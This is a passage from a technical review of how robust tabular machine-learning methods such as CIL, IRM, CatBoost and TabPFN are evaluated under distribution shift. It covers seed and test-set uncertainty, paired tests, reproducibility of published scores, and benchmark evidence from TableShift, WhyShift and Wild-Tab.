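
On fraud, the p-value of 0.03 against ERM is weaker evidence for CIL than it would be from a single comparison, because Lin and colleagues compared CIL with eight other rows on each task. If all the methods were equally good and the eight comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

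The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/8, or about 0.006. CIL's leads over IRMv1 and GroupDRO on house prices are significant at this threshold, but none of the fraud leads in the table above are, including the one over ERM.

Picking the best of many methods, like picking the best of many settings, exaggerates its lead. If nine methods are equally good and each reported mean over five runs is off by about 0.5 points, the best of the nine will score about 0.7 points too high on average. Those extra 0.7 points would disappear in a rerun with new seeds.

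CIL ranks first on all three real tables, which is evidence in its favour that tests on single tasks miss. If nine methods were equally good, a particular one would come first on all three by chance only once in 729 times, so luck with seeds is a poor explanation for the whole pattern. Unequal tuning could still explain it, because a method whose developers chose its settings with more care will tend to win on every table.

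### How many test records the fraud task has

All of these tests assume that the test records are fixed, so they only assess whether CIL would beat ERM again on the same claims. They don't show which method will do better on next year's claims from customers over 50, which is what an insurer wants to know.

The accuracy a model gets on n randomly chosen records has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

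where p is its true accuracy. With p at 75%, the result depends heavily on n:

| Test records | Standard error of the accuracy |
|---|---|
| 150 | 3.5 points |
| 500 | 1.9 points |
| 3,100 | 0.8 points |
| 9,300 | 0.4 points |

The number of test claims in the fraud task is unknown, but 150 is plausible if Lin and colleagues used the small Kaggle file. The 95% interval for a model that scores 75% on 150 claims runs from about 68% to 82%, which covers six of the nine fraud scores in their main table. If they used the larger file, a fifth of it would be about 3,100 claims. Based on the average number of houses per construction year, the house-price test set would have about 9,300 houses if the data came from King County and about 500 if they came from Ames.

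More seeds don't reduce this error, because every run scores the same 150 claims. If those claims happen to be unusually easy, they are easy for all the runs. Suppose the claims contribute 3.5 points of uncertainty and the seeds contribute 1.4 points per run. The uncertainty of an average over k runs is then roughly

√(3.5² + 1.4²/k)

or 3.6 points with five runs and 3.5 with a hundred. Only more claims would help.

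### Why a paired test is tighter

The standard error of 3.5 points applies to one model's accuracy. The gap between two models is easier to measure, because easy claims raise both scores. Suppose an old and a new method score the same 150 claims, and the counts are as follows:

| | Old method right | Old method wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New method right | 105 | 8 |
| New method wrong | 5 | 32 |

The new method gets 113 claims right and the old one 110, a gap of 2 points. If each method had scored its own separate set of 150 claims, the standard error of the gap would be 5.0 points. On shared claims, the 137 cases where the methods agree cancel out, and only the 13 disagreements matter. The standard error falls to

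√(8 + 5 − (8 − 5)²/150) / 150 = 0.024

or 2.4 points.

Under McNemar's test, if the methods were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of the 13 disagreements. The new method would then win eight or more 29% of the time, so its lead is weak evidence that it is better. It would need to win at least 11 of the 13, a lead of nine claims or 6 points, to reach a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

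The paired test requires the number of test records on which the two methods disagree, which can't be calculated from their accuracies. Lin and colleagues report only accuracies, so the following estimates assume that the methods disagree on 10% of the records. The estimates combine the resulting uncertainty with the seed noise from the Welch tests.

| Comparison | Test records | Gap | Uncertainty from seeds | Uncertainty from test records | Combined |
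|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, CIL and ERM | 150 | 2.17 | 0.83 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Fraud, CIL and ERM | 3,100 | 2.17 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| Houses, CIL and IRMv1 | 500 | 3.89 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Houses, CIL and IRMv1 | 9,300 | 3.89 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

As a rule of thumb, a gap should be at least twice its combined uncertainty to count as evidence that one method is better. With 150 test claims, CIL's lead on fraud is smaller than its uncertainty, so it is not evidence that CIL is better for older customers. With 3,100 claims, the lead would just meet the threshold, before any correction for the number of methods. CIL's lead on house prices meets it with either file, and by a comfortable margin if the houses are in King County.

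These figures still don't include variation from the sample of training records, the tuning, or the choice of year or age at which the table is split. Drawing another random sample from the same file would account for only the first of these.

### One method, several published errors

Repeated runs by one team share its code, settings and mistakes, so having another team reproduce the result with the same method is a stricter check. Several papers report squared errors for the normalised house prices, using what they describe as the same split at 1950.

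TIVA has four different published errors on this split. Tan, Yong and colleagues (2023), who proposed it in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, reported 0.305 for a variant that learns new features from the inputs and 0.328 for one that selects among the inputs, both without standard deviations. Lai and Wang (2024) reported 0.442, and the 2025 total-variation paper reported 0.387.

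Seed noise doesn't explain the difference between the 2024 and 2025 TIVA results. The standard deviations over ten runs are 0.002 in 2024 and 0.041 in 2025, and a Welch test gives a t of 4.2 and a p-value of about 0.002. Lai and Wang's TIVA was a linear model, but the standard deviation was about 20 times larger in 2025, which suggests that TIVA included a neural network by then. If so, the two papers tested different models under the same name, which could explain the difference.

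The figures for ERM, IRM, GroupDRO, HRM, EIIL and ZIN in Tan and colleagues' table match those in the original paper on ZIN to four decimal places. Separate training runs would almost never agree that closely, so Tan and colleagues must have copied the figures, and their table doesn't independently confirm the errors for these methods.

Lai and Wang did rerun the methods. Comparing their errors on the training houses with the original ones helps to show where the disagreements come from:

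| Method | Training error, original paper | Training error, Lai and Wang | Change in test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.114 | 0.106 | −0.04 |
| GroupDRO | 0.121 | 0.127 | +0.05 |
| ZIN | 0.228 | 0.224 | +0.10 |
| TIVA, feature learning | 0.239 | 0.258 | +0.14 |
| HRM | 0.347 | 0.558 | +0.13 |
| IRM | 0.133 | 0.566 | +0.37 |
| EIIL | 0.684 | 0.110 | −0.57 |

ERM, GroupDRO and ZIN each fit the training houses almost equally well in both papers, so the two teams probably used nearly the same data and target. The difference in ERM's test error between the papers is smaller than one standard deviation across seeds, so variation between seeds can explain it.

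IRM's training error is more than four times as high in Lai and Wang's 2024 runs as in the original paper. A stronger penalty keeps a model from fitting the training houses closely, so they probably trained IRM with a much stronger penalty or for a different length of time. EIIL's training error is lower in their runs than in the original paper and almost the same as ERM's, which suggests that its penalty had almost no effect. EIIL had the highest test error of all the methods in the original paper, close to that of always predicting the average, but the second lowest in 2024. These two results mainly show that EIIL's performance on house prices depends on the settings.

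The rise in ZIN's test error from 0.334 to 0.429 looks more like bad luck, because the standard deviation in Lai and Wang's ten runs was 0.199. That would fit nine runs at about 0.37 and one at about 1.0, the error of a model that has learned nothing. The large standard deviation also weakens Lai and Wang's claim that their own method improves on ZIN. Their error of 0.340 is 0.090 lower, but the Welch test gives a t of only 1.36 and a p-value of 0.2. In the 2025 paper, ZIN's error was slightly lower than that of the same method, at 0.320 against 0.334. The evidence that their method beat ERM in 2024 is much stronger, with a t of 4.2 over the ten runs.

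Other differences between the papers could matter as well:

- **The inputs.** The two total-variation papers use two fewer than the papers on ZIN and TIVA.
- **The file.** The teams may not all have used the same houses. Like Liu and colleagues, Yu and colleagues describe houses from King County but link to the Ames competition, so the link is weak evidence of which houses anyone used.
- **The average.** Some teams may have averaged over the test periods and others over all the test houses.

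None of these can explain why EIIL improved so much while IRM got so much worse. The teams must have differed in how they trained each method. Researchers therefore can't safely copy a rival method's score from an earlier paper, as Tan and colleagues did, because the new method's lead would include the effect of every difference between the two teams' procedures.

### How many seeds and cuts a gap needs

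Researchers can work out the number of seeds before they start. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a true gap d with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If s² is the average of the two methods' variances between seeds, each method needs about

n = 16 s²/d²

runs. For small n the formula comes out a run or two too low. With the standard deviations in Lin and colleagues' table, it gives these numbers:

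| CIL compared with | Gap in points | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, houses | 5.35 | 8 |
| ERM, fraud | 2.17 | 6 |
| REx with ten bins, fraud | 1.81 | 10 |
| REx with two bins, fraud | 0.58 | 75 |

Five runs were therefore too few for all of these comparisons, but not by much for the first three. Published gaps tend to be too large, because researchers publish the methods that came out ahead. Planning for half the published gap is safer, but it requires four times as many runs. Training a small network 30 or 40 times on a table with a few thousand rows takes very little computing time.

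The number of test records also limits how small a gap a study can detect. If two methods disagree on 10% of the records, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap requires about 2,000 test records with a paired test and about 7,400 with separate test sets. A researcher with 150 claims can expect to detect only gaps of about 7 points or more. If the gap is smaller, it makes sense to use a larger table or drop the claim that one method is better.

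The cut matters most for a general claim, such as that CIL works better than ERM on houses of unfamiliar ages. Each cut gives one measurement of the gap, however many seeds the researcher runs. Suppose the true gap varies between cuts with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the gap measured with one seed per method varies by 1.84 points around its value for that cut. A researcher who can afford 50 runs of each method could divide them in several ways:

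| Cuts | Seeds per cut | Uncertainty of the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 10 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 5 | 0.8 points |

Running fifty seeds on one cut measures the gap at that cut very precisely but gives almost no information about the gap at other cuts. With ten cuts, five seeds each are enough.

The standard deviation of 2.3 is invented, because none of the papers on the housing and fraud tasks reports a gap at more than one cut. A pilot with four or five cuts would give a measured value. If it came out at 2.3, detecting an average gap of 2.4 points would take about nine cuts. The King County table allows nine, one every ten years from 1920 to 2000, but neighbouring cuts share most of their houses, so the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives. The three sliding splits that Rubachev and colleagues use in TabReD, with 15 seeds on each, overlap in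 the same way. However, their runs cover eight tables, and adding a table supports a claim about methods in general better than adding a cut.

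## Whether ordinary test scores predict scores beyond the cut

Instead of using invariant learning, an insurer that wants to cover customers over 50 can tune several ordinary models on the records it has and keep the one with the best in-distribution (ID) score. This works only if the model that does best on familiar records also does best beyond the cut. The papers on house prices and fraud can't show whether it does, because they compare invariant learning methods only with each other and with small networks. Larger benchmarks compare some of these methods with gradient-boosted decision trees (GBDTs).

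### The 15 tasks of TableShift

TableShift, the benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, has 15 tasks with a yes-or-no target, from finance, health care, education and public policy. Most of its shifts hold out categories, such as a region of the country or a type of insurance. None uses a date or a person's age, but five tasks cut an attribute that has an order:

| Task | Split index | Training side | "Yes" answers, training side | "Yes" answers, beyond the cut |
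|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | outside credit score | above 63 | 25.5% | 56.9% |
| Childhood lead | family income divided by the poverty line | 1.3 or more | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| Sepsis | hours in intensive care | up to 47 | 1.2% | 7.5% |
| Hypertension | body mass index, in categories | underweight or normal | 40.2% | 58.4% |
| Unemployment | level of education | high-school equivalent or higher | 3.4% | 5.2% |

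The credit task simulates a lender that has only served people with good scores and then starts lending to others. Gardner and colleagues took the threshold of 63 from the winning entry in an earlier competition. Their appendix describes the target as falling at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, but their summary table calls it repayment, which would make the training borrowers the riskier group. The arithmetic below is the same under either definition.

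Gardner and colleagues kept a task in their benchmark only if tuned GBDTs did significantly worse beyond the split. Where several splits were plausible, they chose the one with the largest drop in performance. For sepsis, splitting by hospital produced no drop, so they split by length of stay instead. The benchmark therefore can't show how often shifts make predictions worse.

The comparison covered 19 methods: four ordinary ones (a plain MLP, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), five networks designed for tables, and ten methods meant to resist shifts, including IRM, REx and GroupDRO. Each method had 100 tuning trials per task, and its settings were chosen on validation records from the training range, so no record from beyond the split influenced a model.

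### Choosing a model by its ID score

The per-task scores allow a direct check of the insurer's strategy. For each task, one can pick the model with the highest ID accuracy and see how far its OOD accuracy falls short of the best that any of the methods reached. Six of the tasks show the range of outcomes:

| Task | Model with the best ID accuracy | Its ID accuracy | Its OOD accuracy | Best OOD accuracy of any method |
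|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | LightGBM | 67.8 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Voting | XGBoost | 89.8 | 85.1 | 86.0 |
| Deaths in hospital | LightGBM | 94.6 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| Public health insurance | CatBoost | 81.4 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Answers on a tutoring site | CatBoost | 94.3 | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| Home-equity credit | ResNet | 74.8 | 43.1 | 58.2 |

Choosing the model with the best ID accuracy loses at most 0.9 points on 14 of the 15 tasks, however one breaks ties. A real firm would choose by validation scores rather than test scores, so it might lose slightly more. But the ID score poorly predicts how well the chosen model will do beyond the cut. CatBoost's accuracy on the tutoring site fell by almost 36 points at schools it had not seen, yet it was still within a point of the best model there.

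On the credit task, the strategy loses 15.1 points. The ID test set has only 278 borrowers, so the 95% interval around a score of 74.5% runs from about 69% to 80%, and the ID scores can barely separate the models. Eight of the 12 methods scored exactly 74.5% before the cut and 43.1% after it, the same as predicting "no" for every borrower. CatBoost scored slightly lower on the ID test, at 72.7%, but reached 58.2% beyond the cut. Predicting "yes" for everyone there scores almost as well, at 56.9%.

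### What a correlation of 0.81 means

Gardner and colleagues summarise the relation between the two scores with a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. A correlation describes how closely points follow a rising straight line. It doesn't depend on how high the line lies or how steeply it rises, so it can't tell a small drop from a large one. Suppose four models have these accuracies on two tasks:

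| Model | ID accuracy on both tasks | OOD accuracy, first task | OOD accuracy, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 58 | 45 |
| B | 70 | 68 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 78 | 55 |
| D | 90 | 88 | 60 |

On each task, the correlation between accuracy on the ordinary test and accuracy beyond the cut is exactly 1. The best model's accuracy is 2 points lower beyond the cut on the first task and 30 points lower on the second. On the second task, a model that scores ten points higher on the ordinary test scores only five points higher beyond the cut.

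Weak models can also produce most of a correlation. The hypertension task has scores for 12 methods. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains for the worst case among distributions close to the training data, scored 59.8% before the cut and 41.6% after it, the same as answering "no" every time. TabTransformer, a network for tables, was also far behind, at 62.4% and 49.9%. LightGBM scored highest both before and after the cut. The other nine methods were within 0.7 points of each other before the cut.

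| Methods included | Number | Correlation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 0.98 |
| Without DRO and TabTransformer | 10 | 0.64 |
| Also without LightGBM | 9 | −0.13 |

Across all 12 methods, ID scores and scores beyond the cut fall almost on a straight line. Among the nine similar methods, however, ID scores don't help a firm predict which will do best for heavier patients.

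Pooling tasks inflates the correlation further, because some tasks are easy on both sides of the split. A model that always gives the answer that is more common in the training range would score 98.8% ID and 92.5% OOD on sepsis, but 58.4% and 50.6% on predicting whether diabetic patients return to hospital. Over the 15 tasks, the correlation between this model's ID and OOD accuracies is 0.84, slightly higher than the benchmark's 0.81. The pooled correlation is therefore weak evidence that improving a model's ID score will improve its OOD score, and the comparison within each task is better evidence.

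### The part played by label shift

In TableShift, accuracy tends to drop more when the share of "yes" answers differs more between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the two, and a regression on in-distribution accuracy and the change in that share accounts for about 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy.

Some of the accuracy gap comes from a change in how common "yes" answers are. A model that always answers "no" loses one point of accuracy for each point that the share of "yes" answers rises. On childhood lead, that share rose from 2.9% to 8.0%, and the accuracy of all 12 methods fell from 97.1% to 92.0%. On sepsis, all but one method scored within about a tenth of a point of that model beyond the cut. For these two tasks, the accuracy gap measures how much more common the condition is beyond the cut,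 so accuracy is a bad score here for the same reason as in the fraud task. The methods designed for label shift didn't remove the gaps and often lowered accuracy on both sides of the cut.

Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between the size of the drop and their measures of covariate and conditional shift, but they present these results as exploratory. Their measure of conditional shift compares the features that a network computes from the inputs on each side of the split. It doesn't use the targets, so it can't detect a change in P(Y|X), and the role of conditional shift in TableShift is unknown.

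### Robustness methods on the same tasks

Gardner and colleagues report that robustness methods narrow the gap between ID and OOD accuracy, but only by lowering ID accuracy. The averages behind this finding cover different tasks. Seven of the methods need environments, and the tutoring task has over 700 training schools, too many for them to run. The ordinary models did run on it, and it has the largest drop in the benchmark. Leaving it out reduces the plain MLP's average gap from 7.1 points to 4.0. These are averages over the nine tasks that all the methods in the table completed:

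| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3 | 81.8 | 3.5 |
| Plain MLP | 83.5 | 79.5 | 4.0 |
| GroupDRO | 83.2 | 79.1 | 4.1 |
| DANN | 81.6 | 77.0 | 4.6 |
| IRM | 80.0 | 74.9 | 5.1 |
| REx | 78.6 | 72.0 | 6.6 |

On equal terms, none of the seven methods has a smaller gap than the plain MLP, and the two invariant learning methods score lowest on both sides of the cut. Part of their deficit probably comes from incomplete tuning. With a weak enough penalty, IRM is nearly the same as ordinary training, so a complete search that selects on ID accuracy should not leave IRM 3.5 points behind.

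Kolesnikov (2023), in *Wild-Tab*, ran a similar comparison on tasks with numerical targets. Two of the three tables hold minute-by-minute measurements from a cargo ship, one simulated and one real, and the task is to predict how much power the ship uses. The third is a weather table of more than 4 million records, for predicting air temperature. Kolesnikov split the ship data by time and wind speed, and the weather data by time and climate. Both test sets are later than the training data, so the difference between them comes from the unfamiliar winds or climates. The scores are average absolute errors:

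| Table | Ordinary training, familiar conditions | Ordinary training, unfamiliar conditions | Best of nine other methods, unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship power, simulated | 875 kW | 932 kW | 916 kW |
| Ship power, real | 996 kW | 1,576 kW | 1,531 kW |
| Air temperature | 1.35 °C | 1.74 °C | 1.73 °C |

A different method came first on each table, and the winner's lead over ordinary training was never more than about one standard deviation of ordinary training's result. IB-IRM, a version of IRM that also limits how much information the features keep, had the lowest error on the real ship data in unfamiliar winds. On the simulated data it had the lowest error in familiar winds and the highest in unfamiliar ones, so choosing by error in familiar winds would have selected the worst model for unfamiliar ones.

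Kolesnikov chose settings on validation records from unfamiliar conditions, which a firm often won't have. Even the error on those records predicted test error poorly. On the real ship data, a model with ordinary training had an error of 628 kW on the validation records and 1,576 kW on the unfamiliar test records. MLPs with embeddings tended to do worse than the plain MLP beyond the cut. Kolesnikov did not test a GBDT.

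### Where the relation breaks down

WhyShift, a 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, uses five tables: three from the US census, one of taxi rides and one of road accidents. Most settings train models in one state or city and test them in another. The researchers fitted 22 methods with 200 hyperparameter choices each, more than 86,000 configurations in all. For seven settings with 169 pairs of training and test data, they split the drop in XGBoost's accuracy into covariate shift (changes in the inputs) and conditional shift (changes in how the outcome depends on the inputs). Among the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, conditional shift accounted for over half of the fall in 87% of pairs and over 60% of it in 70%.

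They then plotted each configuration's accuracy on the training side against its accuracy on the test side. R² is the share of the variation in test-side accuracy that a straight line accounts for, and it equals the correlation squared. TableShift's correlation of 0.81 corresponds to an R² of 0.66.

| Target | Training data | Test data | XGBoost's drop, points | Share due to conditional shift | R² |
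|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | younger Californians | older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
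| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Severity of accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |

The line fits well in the two settings dominated by covariate shift and poorly in most of the others. The fit doesn't always worsen as the share of conditional shift grows, since the taxi setting has the largest share but a better fit than the four below it. Each R² comes from 4,400 configurations, many of them badly tuned. Weak models usually strengthen a correlation, so an R² of 0.04 despite them means that ID accuracy barely predicted how a model would do in Oregon.

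Conditional shift can break the relation because learning the training side more exactly stops being an advantage. Suppose buyers pay $15,000 for an extra bedroom in old houses and $5,000 in new ones. A model trained on old houses that learned the $15,000 exactly will be off by $10,000 per bedroom on new houses. A cruder model that learned $12,000 is worse on old houses but off by only $7,000 on new ones.

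The New York setting is the closest to a time-ordered split. The researchers trained models on 2010 records to predict from 18 features whether a person had public health insurance, then tested them on records from 2014, 2017 and 2021. It is also the only natural shift in the benchmark where covariate shift dominates. This is surprising because the main parts of the Affordable Care Act, which widened public coverage, took effect in 2014 and should have changed who was insured at a given income. The decomposition measures changes in the model's error, which can stay small even when the relation between the features and coverage changes.

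The people in the age setting's training data are mostly young but include Californians of every age, so the setting is not a cut. One passage of the paper gives the opposite proportions, but the setting's name, "Younger → Older", fits a mostly young training set. With older people in the data, a good model has a chance to learn income patterns at age 50. The R² of 0.84 therefore doesn't carry over to an insurer with no customers over 50, whose models would have to extrapolate.

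The researchers' case study on Puerto Rico is the most useful part for a firm that can get some data from beyond the cut. College graduates in business and teaching jobs showed the largest changes in P(Y|X), and the researchers suspected that language was the cause. When they added a census column for English proficiency, XGBoost's performance drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The column made no significant difference for South Dakota. They also added 250 labelled Puerto Ricans to the 20,000 Californian training records. Choosing them from the group with the largest changes improved accuracy more than choosing them at random. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) studies the same problem across 7,650 pairs of places. Its method encodes records with a large language model and can add information about the place to make up for missing columns.

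In WhyShift, tree ensembles such as XGBoost were competitive in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy under the shift as other methods, so their advantage after it was mostly the one they already had. In the enlarged version by Wang and colleagues, which covered 45 methods, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. For DRO, the choice of underlying model and the tuning mattered more than the set of distributions it guards against, which is what makes it robust.

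### Tabular foundation models under shift

In July 2026, Loza and colleagues studied the same question with nine tabular foundation models, including four versions of TabPFN and two of TabICL. They ran the models with default settings on three TableShift tasks, which covered home-equity credit, childhood lead and voting. AUC was between 0.003 and 0.060 lower out of distribution than in distribution, with the largest drops on childhood lead and the smallest on voting.

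A model gains no AUC by giving every case the same answer, and a pure label shift doesn't change AUC. This explains how most TableShift methods could lose 31 points of accuracy on the credit task while the foundation models lost little AUC.

Loza and colleagues conclude that every model degrades under shift, but two of the three tasks have too few ID records to be sure. The credit task has 278 ID borrowers, about 71 of them "yes" cases, so an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.04. The childhood lead task has 1,476 ID children, but only about 43 have raised lead levels, so its standard error is also about 0.04 if the AUC is near 0.8. A gap of 0.060 is then at most one and a half standard errors. Using five seeds and nine models does not reduce this error, because all of them were tested on the same ID records.

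They also conclude, from scatter plots with at most nine points each, that models with higher ordinary test scores tend to score higher beyond the cut. On the credit task, however, the two versions of TabICL had the best scores beyond the cut but middling ordinary scores. Their comparison of pretraining data is less reliable, because they count TabPFN and Google's TabFM as pretrained on real tables but describe TabFM as learning from hundreds of millions of synthetic ones.

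Memory limits also complicate the ranking. Mitra accepts at most 10,000 training rows, fewer than the 11,807 in childhood lead. LimiX had to use a sample of that table's training rows, even on a graphics card with 47 GB of memory. Neither LimiX nor TabFM has a result for voting. The study doesn't include a GBDT, so it doesn't show whether a firm should prefer a foundation model to one beyond a cut.

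### An alarm that needs no labels

If a firm can't predict its model's OOD score, it may still be able to detect that something has gone wrong. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, published a method for this in November 2026. PFN, or prior-fitted network, is the technical name for models like TabPFN and TabICL. Their method, CALD, takes a batch of 128 new records without labels and decides whether to raise an alarm:

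1. The firm sets aside some labelled records from the training range, called the anchor.
2. The model predicts the new batch in the usual way.
3. A short round of training adjusts only the model's last layers. It rewards correct answers on the anchor and answers on the new batch that contradict the model's own predictions from step 2.
4. If the batch resembles the training data, these two aims conflict, and the error on the anchor stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, the model can contradict itself there without disturbing the anchor, so the anchor error falls.
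5. The firm repeats the procedure on 50 batches of familiar records. It raises an alarm if the new batch's anchor error is below the lowest 5% of these.

If the new records are familiar, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.05 + 1/51, or about 7%. This holds only if the firm fixes the training settings in advance. Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate for their main results using known shifted data, so the guarantee doesn't cover those results.

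A test of CALD on TabPFN and TabICL used 14 datasets and called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. The better of CALD's two versions raised the alarm at least 99% of the time on six of the seven harmful shifts, and 71% of the time on the seventh, a table of heart patients. On four of the seven harmless shifts, the better version correctly stayed silent at least 92% of the time, but it almost always raised a false alarm on bank marketing and hospital readmission. None of the 15 rival detectors balanced catching harmful shifts and avoiding false alarms as well as CALD did.

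The evidence for tables is thin because only seven of the 14 datasets are real tables, and only two of those, the heart patients and a forest-cover table, had harmful shifts. The other seven are images or text that another network had converted into columns. CALD also doesn't cover pure label shift or conditional shift, which should worry an insurer most because TableShift and WhyShift link them most closely to lost accuracy. If an insurer's mix of customers stays the same but their claims double, no method that uses only inputs can detect the change.

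Nguyen and colleagues also ran Drift-Resilient TabPFN, the model trained on synthetic tables that change over time. Its OOD accuracy was 1.4 points lower on average across the 14 datasets. Few of the shifts in those datasets are gradual changes over time, so this result is weak evidence of how the model performs on later records, the task it was built for.

### Invariant learning or a better ordinary model

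A firm facing a cut should begin with a tuned GBDT. Across the TableShift tasks, CatBoost's OOD accuracy averaged 99.4% of the best that any method reached on each task, compared with 91.0% for IRM and 87.6% for REx on the tasks where those methods could be run. CatBoost also led on ID accuracy, so a firm could have chosen it without any records from beyond the cut.

The strongest reason to doubt this advice is that a shortcut's relationship to the outcome can reverse in the test data. In the car-insurance task that researchers built, choosing by ID score would select the model that relies on the customer's sex and fails on the test records. TableShift has no such reversal. Choosing by ID score went badly wrong there only once, on home-equity credit, and that case involved models that ignored their inputs. But 15 tasks are too few to establish that reversals are rare, and researchers who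 split by year or age have published too few comparisons with GBDTs to tell.

TableShift, WhyShift and Wild-Tab also leave out ZIN and CIL, which use a continuous split index. The invariant methods they include mostly received categories as environments. CIL's lead over IRMv1 and GroupDRO on house prices was too large for seed noise to explain, so it may be real, but CatBoost might beat all three by a larger margin.

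Conditional shift is common, and invariant learning is designed to handle relations that change. But it helps only where the change already appears in the training data. No training set of Californians, for example, would have shown that English proficiency matters for income in Puerto Rico.

Before choosing a method, a firm can test whether the relations between features and price are already changing within its own data. If its houses date from 1900 to 1950, it could train CatBoost, a plain network and CIL on those built up to 1939, then rank the three on held-out houses from the same years and again on houses from the 1940s. If CIL moves from last place to first, the relations are already shifting, and its penalty is probably worth the loss of ID accuracy. If the order stays the same, the ordinary ranking is probably the better guide. The test can't detect a relation that first changes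 after 1950. Detecting that takes a few hundred houses built after 1950 with known prices, which the firm could also add to its training data.
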